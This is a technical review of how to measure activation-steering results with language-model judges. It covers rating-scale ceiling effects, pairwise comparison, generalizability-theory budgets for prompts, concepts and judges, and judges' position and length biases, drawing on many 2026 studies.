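*Judging What We Cannot Solve* (Son, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives a clear example of a ceiling effect that comes from the judge. Four open models rated solutions to research-level mathematics problems on a scale from 1 to 10. Each problem had ten solutions, one by an expert and nine by language models, and five of the nine were wrong. Scores from OpenAI's two GPT-OSS models were spread across the scale, while scores from Alibaba's two Qwen3 models clustered near 10, especially those from the larger model. Half the solutions were wrong, so their quality can't explain the clustering.

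The crowding harmed the ranking less than one might expect. The larger Qwen3 model ranked a correct solution above a wrong one 69 per cent of the time, against 71 per cent for the larger GPT-OSS model, counting ties as half a success. Each judge had rated every solution 64 times. A solution that always gets 10 and one that usually gets 10 but sometimes gets 7 look the same on most single calls, but their averages differ. Few steering studies make 64 calls per answer.

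A single call to a judge model can fail to distinguish many of the answers it rates. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) studied best-of-N selection, in which a system generates several answers to a request and keeps the one with the highest score. GPT-5 rated four unsteered answers to each of 5,000 requests on a scale from 0 to 100. It used only about 20 of the 101 available values, and 67 per cent of the pairs of answers to the same request tied. The reference scores supplied with the data tied for 16 per cent of the pairs.

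When the top scores tie, the system has to choose at random. Landesberg measured the effect on selection as recovery, the share of the possible improvement over random choice that the judge achieves. Perfect selection would score 100 per cent, and GPT-5 as judge scored 21 per cent. It picked the best answer 31.6 per cent of the time, compared with about 25 per cent for random guessing. Yet its ratings had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores, which many people would accept. Most of that agreement came from differences between requests, because some requests drew worse answers than others and both sets of scores reflected this. Among answers to the same request, the correlation was 0.27.

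Choosing a steering strength is the same kind of decision, because it compares answers to the same requests. On AxBench's 0–2 scale, total scores over the five instructions used for this choice can take only 11 values, so at least two of the 14 strengths must tie on any one attribute. Combining three attributes breaks some of these ties, but not always for a good reason.

Landesberg also found that a judge looks much better when the test includes easy cases. Adding deliberately unhelpful answers raised the correlation from 0.47 to 0.82 and recovery from 21 to 67 per cent, although the judge was no better at telling the good answers apart. A sweep of steering strengths that ends in gibberish also includes easy cases, so a judge that can tell strength 1 from strength 10 may not help in choosing between 3 and 4.

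### Changing only the numbers

Several experiments from 2026 changed the rating scale while keeping the texts and judges the same, though none used steered text. Kim and colleagues tried 13 numerical ranges on six sets of tasks, with GPT-5-mini as the main judge, and converted every score to a 100-point scale. Compared with the 0–5 scale, 14.2 per cent of the ratings moved by more than 10 points and 5.7 per cent by more than 20. On a set of 500 difficult requests, the average score was 97.4 on the 0–5 scale but 93.3 on both the 0–10 and 0–100 scales. If two papers used different scales, a reader comparing their averages might mistake a four-point drop like this for an effect of steering.

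The stranger ranges show how the judge chooses its numbers.

| Scale | Most common score | Share of ratings | Converted to 0–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5 | 5.0 | 78.9% | 100 |
| 3.7 to 4.7 | 4.6 | 32.9% | 90 |
| 6.2 to 7.2 | 7.0 | 58.5% | 80 |

On the last scale, which ran from 6.2 to 7.2, the judge repeatedly chose 7.0, a familiar round number, instead of the maximum. After conversion, these answers scored 80 instead of 100. No steering study uses this scale, but a judge that favours certain numbers will do so on ordinary scales too.

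The rating range affected some judges much more than others. On science and mathematics answers, changing the scale from 0–5 to 0.74–1.48 shifted 12.7 per cent of GPT-5.4's scores by more than 10 points. The figure was 25.0 per cent for GPT-4o-mini (the AxBench judge) and 99.1 per cent for the small Llama-3.1-8B.

*Change the Number, Change the Answer* (Jo, Kim and Hee, 2026) varied three features of the rating scale: whether it used whole numbers or decimals, how many points it had (3, 5, 11 or 21), and whether it included negative numbers. Five models rated texts for political leaning, sentiment and toxicity. Changing one feature moved the average score by about a tenth of the scale. When the researchers divided the scale into low, middle and high, it also moved roughly 20 per cent of texts into a different category. A detailed rubric barely changed either figure.

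Toxicity was by far the most sensitive, with 29 to 40 per cent of texts changing category, compared with 8 to 10 per cent for sentiment. Jo and colleagues suggest this is because sentiment runs between two opposites, so zero is a natural midpoint, while toxicity runs from none to a lot. On a scale from −5 to 5, the models seemed to use 0 for "not toxic", which the conversion then treated as moderately toxic. Most steering targets also run from none to a lot, such as how much a recipe mentions a bridge. A scale that starts at zero is therefore safer, even when some steering strengths are negative.

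Changing the rating scale altered the scores more than the order of the texts. Agrawal and Mamidi (2026), in *Presentation Sensitivity in Typed Decision Models for Subjective Text Evaluation*, tested judges that return a score without writing anything. They replaced the original four- or five-level rubrics with three or seven levels. One judge, Jev, rated humour 7.6 points lower out of 100 with seven levels and relevance 5.9 points higher with three. Its rankings barely changed, with correlations of 0.963 to 0.996 between the old and new scales. Another judge, Clef Flash, changed its relevance rankings more, with correlations of 0.903 to 0.938. The new rubrics also described the levels in different words, so the number of levels may not fully explain these changes. Son and colleagues, again using 64 calls per solution, found correlations above 0.9 between rankings from three prompts, one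 of which asked only whether the solution was correct.

Changing the rating scale should therefore affect a ranking of steering methods less than it affects a cut-off such as Jin and colleagues' minimum coherence of 75. But these correlations come from texts that varied widely in quality, so they give little evidence about the order of two neighbouring steering strengths.

### Range–frequency theory

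The surrounding texts can shift a rating even when the scale stays the same. Allen Parducci, a psychologist, proposed an explanation in the 1960s called range–frequency theory. According to the theory, people who rate a set of items compromise between two habits. They divide the range from the lowest item to the highest into equal steps, and they try to use each score equally often. The resulting judgement is

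J = w·R + (1 − w)·F

where R is the item's position between the two extremes, F is its position in the ranking, and w is the weight on the range. Both positions run from 0 to 1, and in experiments w is usually about 0.5.

Suppose a rater reads five answers and one of them mentions the bridge four times. The theory predicts that the rating of that answer will depend on the other four answers.

| Mentions in the five answers | R | F | Predicted rating out of 100 |
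|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2, **4**, 10 | 0.40 | 0.75 | 57.5 |
| 0, **4**, 7, 9, 10 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 32.5 |
| 0, 1, 2, **4**, 20 | 0.20 | 0.75 | 47.5 |

Between the first row and the second, the extremes stay the same but the answer drops from fourth place to second. In the third row, a single extreme answer widens the range. If one group of people rated only weakly steered answers and another only strongly steered ones, both groups would spread their scores over the scale, and their averages would be too close together. Giving every rater the same shuffled mix of strengths avoids this.

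The theory fits human raters better than the usual model judge, which sees one answer per call and so has no set to compare it with. According to the theory, a person who has read fifty fluent answers will start to give lower scores for small flaws. A model judge that sees only one answer can't adjust in this way, which may partly explain why its scores crowd at the top of the scale. Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* that model judges rate generously because most answers look strong in isolation. The theory cannot explain why judges favour certain numbers, though, because a judge that divided the range from 6.2 to 7.2 into equal steps would give its best answers 7.2.

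### Finer scales and weighted scores

A scale with more points might reduce ties. Girrbach and colleagues tested this on 5,000 requests, each with two unsteered answers, one of which GPT-4 had preferred. Twelve model judges rated every answer separately, once on a scale of 1 to 5 and once on a scale of 1 to 10. The last two columns of the table below show how much the 10-point scale changed the share of pairs that each judge put in the same order as GPT-4 and the share it put in the opposite order.

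| Judge | Ties, 1–5 | Ties, 1–10 | Same order as GPT-4 | Opposite order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | 42.5% | 27.1% | +11.1 points | +4.3 points |
| Phi-4 | 62.2% | 39.7% | +13.3 points | +9.2 points |
| InternLM2.5 20B | 69.0% | 33.8% | +17.4 points | +17.8 points |

Ties became rarer for all three judges, but only Llama benefited much from the extra points. InternLM broke ties about as well as chance would. Five of the twelve judges gained more disagreements than agreements with GPT-4, so fewer ties don't prove that a longer scale has helped. Judges also don't always use all the points available to them. GPT-5 used only 20 of 101 values.

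A probability-weighted score averages the possible ratings, weighting each by the probability the judge assigns to it. This makes exact ties rare without lengthening the scale. Girrbach and colleagues compared it with ordinary ratings from 1 to 10 on ten collections of answer pairs, breaking ties at random. Average accuracy rose from 76 to 80 per cent for Llama 3.3 70B and from 74 to 80 for Phi-4, but fell from 74 to 64 for Qwen3 14B. Prometheus, a model trained specifically as a judge, didn't follow the prompt and produced no usable scores. When the judges had to rank answers from 22 models, Qwen3 14B's weighted scores had a weak negative correlation (−0.15) with the reference ranking.

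Girrbach and colleagues attribute Qwen3 14B's failure to poorly calibrated probabilities. Their printed formula also omits the division by the total probability of the number tokens, which may have contributed. In either case, researchers could detect the problem before a study by testing the model on a few dozen pairs with a known order.

Rescaling the finished scores does not help, because no increasing curve can separate two answers that have the same score. Landesberg fitted curves that brought five judges' scores closer to the reference. The overall correlation rose by about 23 per cent on average, but recovery fell by 0.3 points.

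### Harder anchors

Researchers can also redefine the top score so that ordinary good text no longer reaches it. For fluency, a 2 might require prose that an editor would not change. For the bridge, the highest score might be illustrated with an example more extreme than anything the model is likely to write. This leaves room at the top of the scale only if the judge applies the stricter definition. Son and colleagues' rubric reserved 10 for completely correct and rigorous solutions, but the Qwen3 judges' scores still clustered near 10.

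Kim and colleagues showed that the description of the top score can change a judge's behaviour. They told GPT-5-mini to give the maximum to any fully correct or excellent answer. For mathematics answers on the scale from 6.2 to 7.2, the share of scores more than 10 points away from the 0–5 result fell from 64.8 to 3.2 per cent. The two scales agreed because 95.4 per cent of the answers now received the top score, which is fine for marking mathematics but no use for ranking good answers. On the difficult user requests, where "excellent" is a matter of opinion, 71.6 per cent of scores still differed by more than 10 points.

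### Comparing the answers that tie

Pairwise comparison recovered much of what GPT-5's ratings had lost. Landesberg gave the same judge 7,000 pairs of answers and let it choose one or call a tie. Ties fell from 59.8 to 3.9 per cent, and recovery rose from 21.1 to 61.2 per cent. The pairs included 500 easy ones, which raise the scores of both methods. The 3,662 pairs that had tied on ratings although the reference preferred one answer are a better test. GPT-5 now picked a winner in nearly all of them and was right 78.5 per cent of the time, so it could often detect differences that its ratings had not shown.

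Landesberg found that judges did worse when they compared all four answers to a request in pairs, on a fixed token budget, than when they rated them. This was true of GPT-4.1-mini and, in a small trial, of GPT-5.

Comparison also does not help when the answers really are equal. Steen and Markert had people judge five unsteered summaries of each of 100 news articles, four written by systems and one by a human. For each attribute, coherence and repetition, one group of 60 raters used a seven-point scale and another ranked each article's summaries without ties. To measure reliability, the researchers repeatedly split the judgements into two halves with no raters or articles in common, and correlated the systems' scores between the halves.

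| Attribute | Reliability of ratings | Reliability of ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| Repetition | 0.95 | 0.91 |

Ranking was slightly better for coherence, where the ratings were well spread. For repetition, most ratings were 7 out of 7, because most summaries repeated nothing. A higher maximum would not have separated these summaries, since none of them could be less repetitive. Raters who had to rank them put them in a more or less arbitrary order, and some told the researchers they found this difficult. The ratings were more accurate because they allowed the summaries to tie.

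Pairwise comparison therefore works best as a second step after absolute rating, with ties allowed. If four of AxBench's 14 strengths share the highest concept score, comparing those four takes only 6 judgements per instruction. If most of those comparisons are also ties, the weakest of the four strengths is the sensible choice, since stronger steering tends to do more damage.

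## How many prompts and judges a reliable result needs

If one steering method averages 1.2 and another 1.1, a researcher needs to know whether the difference would hold with different prompts or a different judge. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026) showed that running more prompts, the usual remedy, helps only up to a point, because part of the error comes from the judge and doesn't shrink as the judge reads more answers.

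The argument is based on generalizability theory, which is used in educational testing to estimate how much of a student's mark reflects the student and how much reflects the examiner or the choice of questions. Anand replaces the student with a system, meaning a language model with a particular set-up. For steering, a system would be one method at one strength.

### Where the variation comes from

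Suppose several judges score every system's answers to the same prompts, then score them all again. The theory splits the variation in these scores into parts.

| Part | Symbol | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| System | σₛ² | Some systems are better than others overall |
| Prompt | σₚ² | Some requests are easier than others |
| Judge | σⱼ² | Some judges are more lenient than others |
| System and prompt | σₛₚ² | One vector copes with recipes but not with legal advice |
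| System and judge | σₛⱼ² | One judge minds repetition more than the others do, and marks down a vector that causes it |
| Prompt and judge | σₚⱼ² | One judge is harsh on recipes, whoever wrote them |
| All three | σₛₚⱼ² | One judge happens to like one system's answer to one request |
| Repeats | σₑ² | The same judge gives the same answer a different score the next time |

An easy prompt or a lenient judge raises every system's score equally, so neither affects the gap between two systems that share prompts and judges. Harshness on recipes cancels in the same way. With nₚ prompts, nⱼ judges and nᵣ repeats, the remaining parts give each system's average score an error variance of

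σ_δ² = σₛₚ²/nₚ + σₛⱼ²/nⱼ + σₛₚⱼ²/(nₚnⱼ) + σₑ²/(nₚnⱼnᵣ)

Reliability is the share of variation between the averages that reflects real differences between systems, σₛ² / (σₛ² + σ_δ²). By convention, 0.8 is good enough. The smallest detectable difference between two systems is 1.96 × √(2σ_δ²), with a factor of 2 because both averages contain error. This definition is lenient, since a test would detect a true difference of exactly that size only about half the time.

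Extra prompts shrink every term of the error except σₛⱼ²/nⱼ. If a judge dislikes repetition more than other judges do, it will mark down the repetitive vector on the first recipe and on the thousandth. Averaging over a thousand recipes gives a very precise measurement of that judge's opinion. With one judge and unlimited prompts, reliability can therefore rise no higher than

σₛ² / (σₛ² + σₛⱼ²)

Anand's results for MT-Bench, a public collection of test questions, show how soon this limit starts to matter. On a 0–5 scale, the system part was 0.044, the system-and-prompt part 0.286 and the three-way part 0.267. The reported reliabilities imply about 0.029 for the system-and-judge part and 0.10 for repeats. The formula then gives these results for a single run:

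| Prompts | Judges | Smallest detectable difference, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1 | 0.63 |
| 80 | 1 | 0.54 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.48 |
| Unlimited | 1 | 0.47 |
| 30 | 2 | 0.48 |
| 30 | 4 | 0.39 |

Two judges who each score 30 answers per system do about as well as one judge who scores 1,000.

### The limits Anand measured

The main experiment covered 42 systems (14 models with three prompt set-ups each). Nine model judges scored every answer three times on a scale from 0 to 5. The prompts came from three public collections (MT-Bench, Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2) and a fourth set that Anand had screened for prompts on which systems differ widely.

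Six of the judges were current models from two companies. The other three were a deliberately weak model, an older model, and a second copy of one of the six that Anand accessed through a different provider. The table gives the highest reliability a single judge could reach with unlimited prompts, and the number of judges needed for a reliability of 0.8 with 30 prompts and three repeats.

| Prompts | Limit, nine judges | Limit, six current judges | Judges needed, from the nine | Judges needed, from the six |
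|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 0.600 | 0.798 | 25 | 5 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 0.706 | 0.829 | 7 | 3 |
| Screened set | 0.746 | 0.929 | 2 | 1 |
| Arena-Hard | 0.792 | 0.918 | 2 | 1 |

The six-judge figures are the better guide because nobody would choose to use the weak judge, and they are much less alarming. One current judge is enough on two of the four sets. On MT-Bench the limit falls 0.002 short of 0.8, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.68 to 0.87, so the claim that no number of prompts would be enough there barely holds.

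With 30 prompts, one run and one judge from the panel of nine, the smallest detectable difference ranged from 0.58 points on AlpacaEval 2 to 1.24 on the screened set. The screened set's figure was the largest only because its systems were so far apart. Their average scores spanned 2.63 points, against 1.09 on MT-Bench, so the screened set still resolved more of the differences between its systems.

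The wording of the judge's task mattered as much as the number of judges. Anand rescored MT-Bench answers using the benchmark's own instructions, its 1–10 scale and its reference answers for mathematics, reasoning and coding questions. On matched material, this cut the number of judges needed from 18 to 3. Steering researchers can also improve their instructions, but they can't supply a reference answer that shows how much of the steered concept an output should contain, so their gain will probably be smaller.

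### Whether the limits apply to steering

None of the 42 systems was a steered model. The formula holds for any study in which the same judges score every system on the same prompts, but the limits apply to another study only if the ratio of the judges' leanings to the real differences between systems is about the same as in Anand's experiment.

The size of the real differences depends on which systems a researcher compares. When Anand kept only ten current frontier models, the share of variation due to differences between systems fell to 2.8 per cent on MT-Bench and 1.9 per cent on the screened set. For two systems next to each other in the true top ten, one judge got the order wrong 45 to 49 per cent of the time, barely better than chance. One judge will order most of a full sweep of steering strengths correctly, but neighbouring strengths are closer in quality, more like the frontier models.

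Judges' leanings on steered text are harder to predict. Judges should agree on gibberish, which everyone recognises, but they may differ on how much a clumsy repetition matters. Pan and colleagues' two model judges disagreed about one method's net effect, which hints at such a leaning, although with only 50 questions some of the disagreement is probably noise. A proper estimate would need several judges to score the same steered answers from several methods, which takes little effort.

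### The same analysis for pairwise judging

Anand also had four judges compare each of 12 systems with GPT-4o-mini on 24 prompts, with every pair shown in both orders. After dropping incomplete data, Anand estimated the single-judge limit at 0.986, with an interval from 0.934 to 1.000, and concluded that the low limits come from rating against a general rubric, not from using model judges.

The size of the improvement is less certain than the two limits suggest. They differ in more than method, because the pairwise test had fewer systems and fewer judges than the main experiment. Without the oldest models, the pairwise limit was 0.954 in one order and 0.974 in the other, and the lowest interval bound was 0.824. Anand points out that 0.824 is still above the rating limits of 0.600 to 0.798, but with the six current judges, three of the four rating limits are higher than 0.824.

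One judge can miss small differences even when the limit is near 1. The systems' win rates ran from 10 to 87 per cent, a spread so wide that almost any leaning by a judge is small in comparison. With one judge, the smallest detectable difference was 19.1 percentage points at 30 prompts and 10.1 at 500. The published variances imply that it would stay above about 9 points however many prompts the judge read. The steering effects in Pan and colleagues' main experiment were 5.9 and 14.0 points, so if steered text behaves similarly, a single judge could miss effects of the size that researchers report.

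Showing the pairs in only one order would have added a larger error. A system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first than when it came second. This advantage varied between systems (standard deviation 7.3 points, maximum 25), so it would not cancel out even if every system always came first. By comparison, the median improvement in 53 win-rate results that Anand collected from published papers was 7.0 points.

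### When inconsistent verdicts do little harm

Brocai and Becker (2026) argue in *Pair Difficulty Matters* that a judge that changes its verdict when the answers swap places often does little harm to a ranking. They start from the Bradley–Terry model, in which reversing a verdict changes the logarithm of its probability by exactly the gap between the two answers' scores. If one answer is expected to win 55 per cent of the time, the gap is 0.20 and either verdict fits the model almost equally well. At 90 per cent, the gap is 2.20, and a reversed verdict contradicts the model eleven times as strongly.

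They simulated judges that all agreed with people on exactly 60 per cent of pairs and differed only in which pairs they got wrong. The final ranking got worse as more of the mistakes fell on pairs with a wide gap, so the agreement rate alone would not have shown which judges produced better rankings.

They then tested six model judges on 200 school texts that teachers had compared for readability and 200 student essays with human marks. The judges saw each pair in both orders. Gemma-3-4B gave the same verdict both times on only 22 per cent of the readability pairs, and GPT-5.4-nano on 78 per cent, yet their rankings correlated almost equally with the teachers' ranking, at 0.68 and 0.69. Across the 12 combinations of judge and collection, consistency on the quarter of pairs with the widest gaps correlated at 0.90 with ranking accuracy. For the quarter with the narrowest gaps, the correlation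 was 0.25, which could be chance with so few data points.

This helps when ranking a broad field, such as 20 steering methods of very different quality. It helps less when choosing between strengths 3 and 4, where the gap in quality is narrow. The argument also assumes that each text is compared with many others, so that random reversals average out. This is less likely in a sparse design with only a handful of comparisons per answer. The texts were written by people, so the results do not show how judges behave when one of the answers has started to become incoherent.

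### Better order or better placement

Pairwise judging can look more accurate than rating even when it orders items no better. In *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment*, Huang and Zhou (2026) had GPT-4o-mini assess 232 conference submissions from their titles and abstracts. In one condition, the model rated each submission from 1 to 10. In another, it compared pairs of submissions, and Huang and Zhou converted the results to Elo scores and rescaled them to span the same range.

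The two rankings matched human reviewers' scores about equally well, with correlations of 0.422 for ratings and 0.410 for Elo. But the researchers had set the acceptance score at 6, and the model rated nearly everything 6 or higher. Of the submissions that human reviewers had scored below 6, the ratings identified 4.3 per cent and Elo identified 66.4 per cent. The accept-or-reject decisions alone would therefore have made comparison look far better than rating.

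To find the cause, Huang and Zhou repeated the test on 11,513 submissions and moved each method's cut-off until it rejected the right proportion, 59.5 per cent. The ratings' agreement with reviewers, measured by Cohen's kappa, rose from 0.004 to 0.112, while Elo scores from comparisons reached 0.079. Ratings therefore did better than comparisons with about a quarter as many calls, although neither method agreed with reviewers well enough to be used for deciding submissions. The earlier advantage of comparisons came from where the scores fell on the scale, which was partly due to the stretching.

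Ratings did even better at equal cost. On the smaller set, five ratings per submission cost as much as the Elo tournament, and their average correlated at 0.482 with the reviewers. A single rating was noisy, with an intraclass correlation of 0.417 between runs. By the Spearman-Brown formula, averaging five ratings would raise that to about 0.78.

These results are compatible with Anand's, because Huang and Zhou measured how well one judge's order matched human scores, while Anand measured how far judges agreed with one another. But Huang and Zhou's results weaken the case for switching to comparisons by default. A researcher who finds that every steering strength passes a coherence cut-off of 75 should try a different cut-off before switching. However, Huang and Zhou updated their Elo scores one result at a time, and a Bradley–Terry fit to all the results at once might have done better. The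 outcome also depended on the model. With Llama 3.3 70B, a tournament produced the best order, though its correlation with the reviewers' scores was only 0.14.

### Errors that every judge shares

Anand's analysis does not count a bias shared by all the judges as error. If every judge prefers long answers, a long-winded system gets higher scores, and the extra points count as a real difference between systems in the formula. Adding more such judges then makes the wrong result look more reliable.

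*Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (Ba, Mancenido and Pan, 2026) tested panels of judges on unsteered material. The majority verdict of 17 judges was wrong 23 per cent of the time on questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test with known answers. Some of those errors came from divided panels, but the researchers warn that judges with similar training can also agree for the same wrong reason.

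Anand found a milder version of the problem on summaries that experts had scored. Going from one judge and ten articles to nine judges and 50 articles raised reliability from 0.711 to 0.959. Agreement with the experts' ranking (Kendall's tau) rose only from 0.596 to 0.710, and it stopped improving before the panel reached nine judges. Several judges would still be needed if they were people, because people's individual biases were larger. Relative to the real differences between systems, these biases were 0.07 to 0.13 for the model judges, 0.34 for the experts and 0.67 for crowd workers.

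### Concepts vary as well as prompts

Steering results also vary by concept, a source of variation that general benchmarks lack. A method may steer well towards weddings and badly towards commas, so its average score depends on which concepts the researchers picked.

Jin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Steering Vector*, measured how much scores vary between and within concepts for a method that moves activations towards a concept in several small steps. They used 100 concepts with ten prompts each and gave each answer an overall score from 0 to 2. The standard deviation was 0.241 across the concepts' average scores and 0.427 across single answers within a concept.

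The first figure is too large as an estimate of how much concepts really differ, because an average over ten prompts still contains some luck. Subtracting that part gives 0.241² − 0.427²/10 = 0.040, or a standard deviation of 0.20. The variance within a concept is 0.18, more than four times as large. With n_c concepts and nₚ prompts for each, the standard error of the overall average is about

√(0.040/n_c + 0.18/(n_c·nₚ))

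Here is what that means for 1,000 answers, if each concept has its own prompts:

| Concepts | Prompts per concept | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 50 | 0.047 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.024 |
| 500 | 2 | 0.016 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.015 |

Adding concepts is better than adding prompts for each concept, even though prompts vary more than concepts, because every new concept also brings new prompts. The gain is small beyond a few hundred concepts, and each concept may need its own training data and vector.

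A steering method that works on some concepts and fails on others needs to be tested on more concepts than one that performs consistently. This variation can depend on how the method was trained. When Jin and colleagues trained their network on 1,862 concepts instead of about 16,000, the corrected standard deviation between new concepts rose from 0.20 to 0.36.

Testing two methods on the same concepts greatly reduces the number of concepts needed. Jin and colleagues compared their method, which moves the activations in three steps, with a version that moves them in one. The difference was 0.178, and their paired test implies a standard error of 0.019. If they had tested each version on a separate set of 100 concepts, the standard error would have been about 0.035, and they would have needed more than three times as many concepts for the same precision.

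Their comparison with a plain written instruction lacked this advantage, because they took the instruction's score from earlier work that used other concepts. On the larger of two models, their method scored 1.113 and the instruction scored 1.091. On the smaller model, a random draw of 100 concepts could move the average by 0.038 either way. If the larger model is similar, the 0.022 lead could easily be due to chance.

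Yang and colleagues computed intervals for their results by resampling the concepts 5,000 times, with each resample using the same concepts at every steering strength. They state that these intervals exclude uncertainty from training and any further uncertainty from generating and judging the answers. The most serious omission is the judge's bias, which is the same in every resample because one judge scored every answer. In Anand's experiment, intervals from resampling only the prompts were too narrow by a factor of 1.3 to 2.8.

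The examples used to build a vector matter too. Yang and colleagues rebuilt each method's interventions from five different samples of 24 examples. On the smaller model, a difference-of-averages vector improved the overall score by 0.027 on average, but the choice of examples changed a typical concept's gain by 0.039. This variation largely averages out over 50 concepts, but it is a good reason not to draw conclusions about a single concept from a single vector.

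### Dividing a budget of 6,000 calls

Suppose a researcher wants to compare two steering methods and can afford 6,000 judge calls for each. Scoring an answer for concept, instruction following and fluency takes three calls, so each method gets 2,000 scorings to divide among concepts, prompts, judges and repeats. Adding concepts to a simplified version of Anand's formula gives an error variance of

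0.040/n_c + 0.14/(n_c·nₚ) + 0.005/nⱼ + 0.04/(n_c·nₚ·nⱼ·nᵣ)

The 0.040 comes from Jin and colleagues' figures. So does the total of 0.18 for differences between answers (0.14) and a judge's inconsistency (0.04), though the split between them is a guess. These values are conservative because some of this variation cancels when both methods share concepts and prompts. The 0.005 is the variance of Anand's nine-judge leaning on MT-Bench, converted from a 0–5 scale to a 0–2 scale. It is the weakest input, so the last column shows the result if the leaning is half as large, which cuts its variance to a quarter.

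| Concepts | Prompts per concept | Judges | Repeats | Smallest detectable difference | With half the leaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20 | 1 | 1 | 0.21 | 0.12 |
| 500 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 100 | 5 | 1 | 4 | 0.21 | 0.12 |
| 100 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| 250 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 0.11 | 0.08 |
| 250 | 1 | 8 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.08 |

With one judge, using five times as many concepts barely helps. Using four judges nearly halves the smallest detectable difference and requires generating only 500 answers instead of 2,000. Going from four judges to eight adds little. A sensible choice is 250 concepts, two prompts and four judges, or 100 concepts and five prompts if each new vector takes a lot of resources to build. These counts don't include any prompts used to choose the steering strength.

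Someone who only wants to know which method GPT-4o-mini rates highest can drop the leaning term and use one judge, but most readers of a steering paper will want the result to hold for other judges too.

Repeating a judgment is the least useful way to use extra judge calls. A new prompt averages out a judge's inconsistency just as well as a repeat does, and it also samples a new answer. Anand likewise found a single run best for every total number of calls tested, with 30 prompts and four judges for 120 calls, and 108 prompts and ten judges for 1,080. Repeats were useful in Huang and Zhou's study because each submission had only one abstract to read.

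The four judges should come from different developers. In a test with five open models, Anand found that judges from different model families disagreed 2.17 times as much as judges from the same family, so four versions of one model give less independent ratings than four models from different families. Using the same model through two providers adds almost no independent information.

A pilot is worth running before spending the whole budget. Twenty concepts, two prompts, four judges and two repeats take 960 calls per method, and give rough estimates to replace the borrowed numbers in the formula. With only two methods, the estimate of the judges' leanings will be very rough, so the pilot should include a few other methods or strengths if possible. The researcher should also check that each repeat is a new reply from the judge. In Anand's first attempt, 99.8 per cent of the repeats were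 stored copies of the judge's earlier reply, which made every judge look perfectly consistent.

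## Judge biases that affect steered text

Adding judges cannot remove a preference that all of them share. Removing it requires changing what the judges see or how they must answer. The best-known shared preferences concern an answer's position, length and author, and most measurements of them come from unsteered text. Steering adds other problems, because the usual judges and automatic checks were not designed for text that repeats one word over and over.

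### Position

A model judge that compares two answers reads them in sequence as a single text. According to earlier work cited in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), language models make best use of the beginning and end of a text, so the verdict can depend on which answer came first. This position bias affects pairwise comparison most, but *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) also reports it in judges that use a rubric.

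Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges in March and April 2026. They showed each judge pairs of MT-Bench answers in both orders and measured how far the win rate of the answer shown first was from 50 per cent. They also correlated the verdicts with the answers' difference in length.

| Judge | Position bias, in points | Correlation with length |
|---|---|---|
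| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.2 | 0.003 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.4 | 0.003 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 4.7 | 0.010 |
| GPT-5.4 | 8.3 | 0.002 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 9.4 | 0.003 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12.5 | 0.001 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 19.2 | 0.001 |

A newer model is not always safer, since GPT-5.4 did worse than GPT-4o-mini, which is almost two years older. Repeating the calls doesn't reveal a bias towards one side. Qwen 3 8B kept favouring the same side, so its verdicts hardly changed between runs (reliability 0.992).

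The bias also depends on the task. Claude Haiku 4.5 had a position bias of only 4.1 points in the same test, but *BayesJudge* (2026) found that the model strongly favoured the second position when comparing summaries. Of the 908 pairs on which the order affected its verdict, it picked whichever summary came second both times in 794 and whichever came first both times in one. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases*, four judges each compared 1,200 pairs of summaries in both orders and could not call a tie. Swapping the order reversed 24 per cent of GPT-OSS-120B's verdicts and 53 per cent of DeepSeek-V3.1's, compared with the 50 per cent expected from random choices.

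The order in which a judge sees two answers affects its choice most when the answers are close in quality, according to the survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026). Neighbouring steering strengths produce such pairs.

Showing every pair in both orders removes the advantage of position but still shrinks real differences. Suppose the judge picks the second answer regardless of quality in 40 per cent of pairs, and the steered answer wins 60 per cent of the rest on merit. The steered answer's win rate is then 76 per cent if it always comes second and 36 per cent if it always comes first. Using both orders equally gives 56 per cent, which is still below the 60 per cent it wins on merit.

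*Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026), which compares systems that look up documents before they answer, counts a win only if the same answer wins in both orders. In the example, this rule recovers the 60 per cent. But the pairs it discards are mostly close ones, so researchers who use it should report how many they dropped.

Another option is to estimate the bias along with the scores. As *DIAL* (2026) notes, the Bradley–Terry model can include an order effect. In its simplest form,

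P(i beats j when i comes first) = 1 / (1 + e^−(sᵢ − sⱼ + b))

where b is the advantage of coming first. If two equally good answers are compared and the first wins 69.2 per cent of the time, b is 0.81, or about 141 Elo points. A single b may not be enough, though, since Anand found that the advantage varied between systems.

Letting the judge reason first also helps. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) tested the small model Qwen3-4B as a judge of unsteered answers. With reasoning switched on, its consistency when the answers swapped places rose from 83.4 to 91.3 per cent. Norman and colleagues switched reasoning off in every judge that had it, so some of their judges may do better in normal use.

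### Length

Jayarao and colleagues suggest that judges without reasoning often rely on surface cues when a comparison is difficult. Length is one of the easiest to use. Studies from 2023 found large effects of style and length, but Norman and colleagues measured correlations close to zero for all 21 judges.

This is a little surprising, because longer answers often contain more useful material, so even a fair judge should sometimes prefer them. Norman and colleagues used only one prompt and warn against assuming that the problem has gone away. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) tested fifteen judges and found a strong preference for longer answers in cheap models, which many steering studies use as judges, but none in frontier models.

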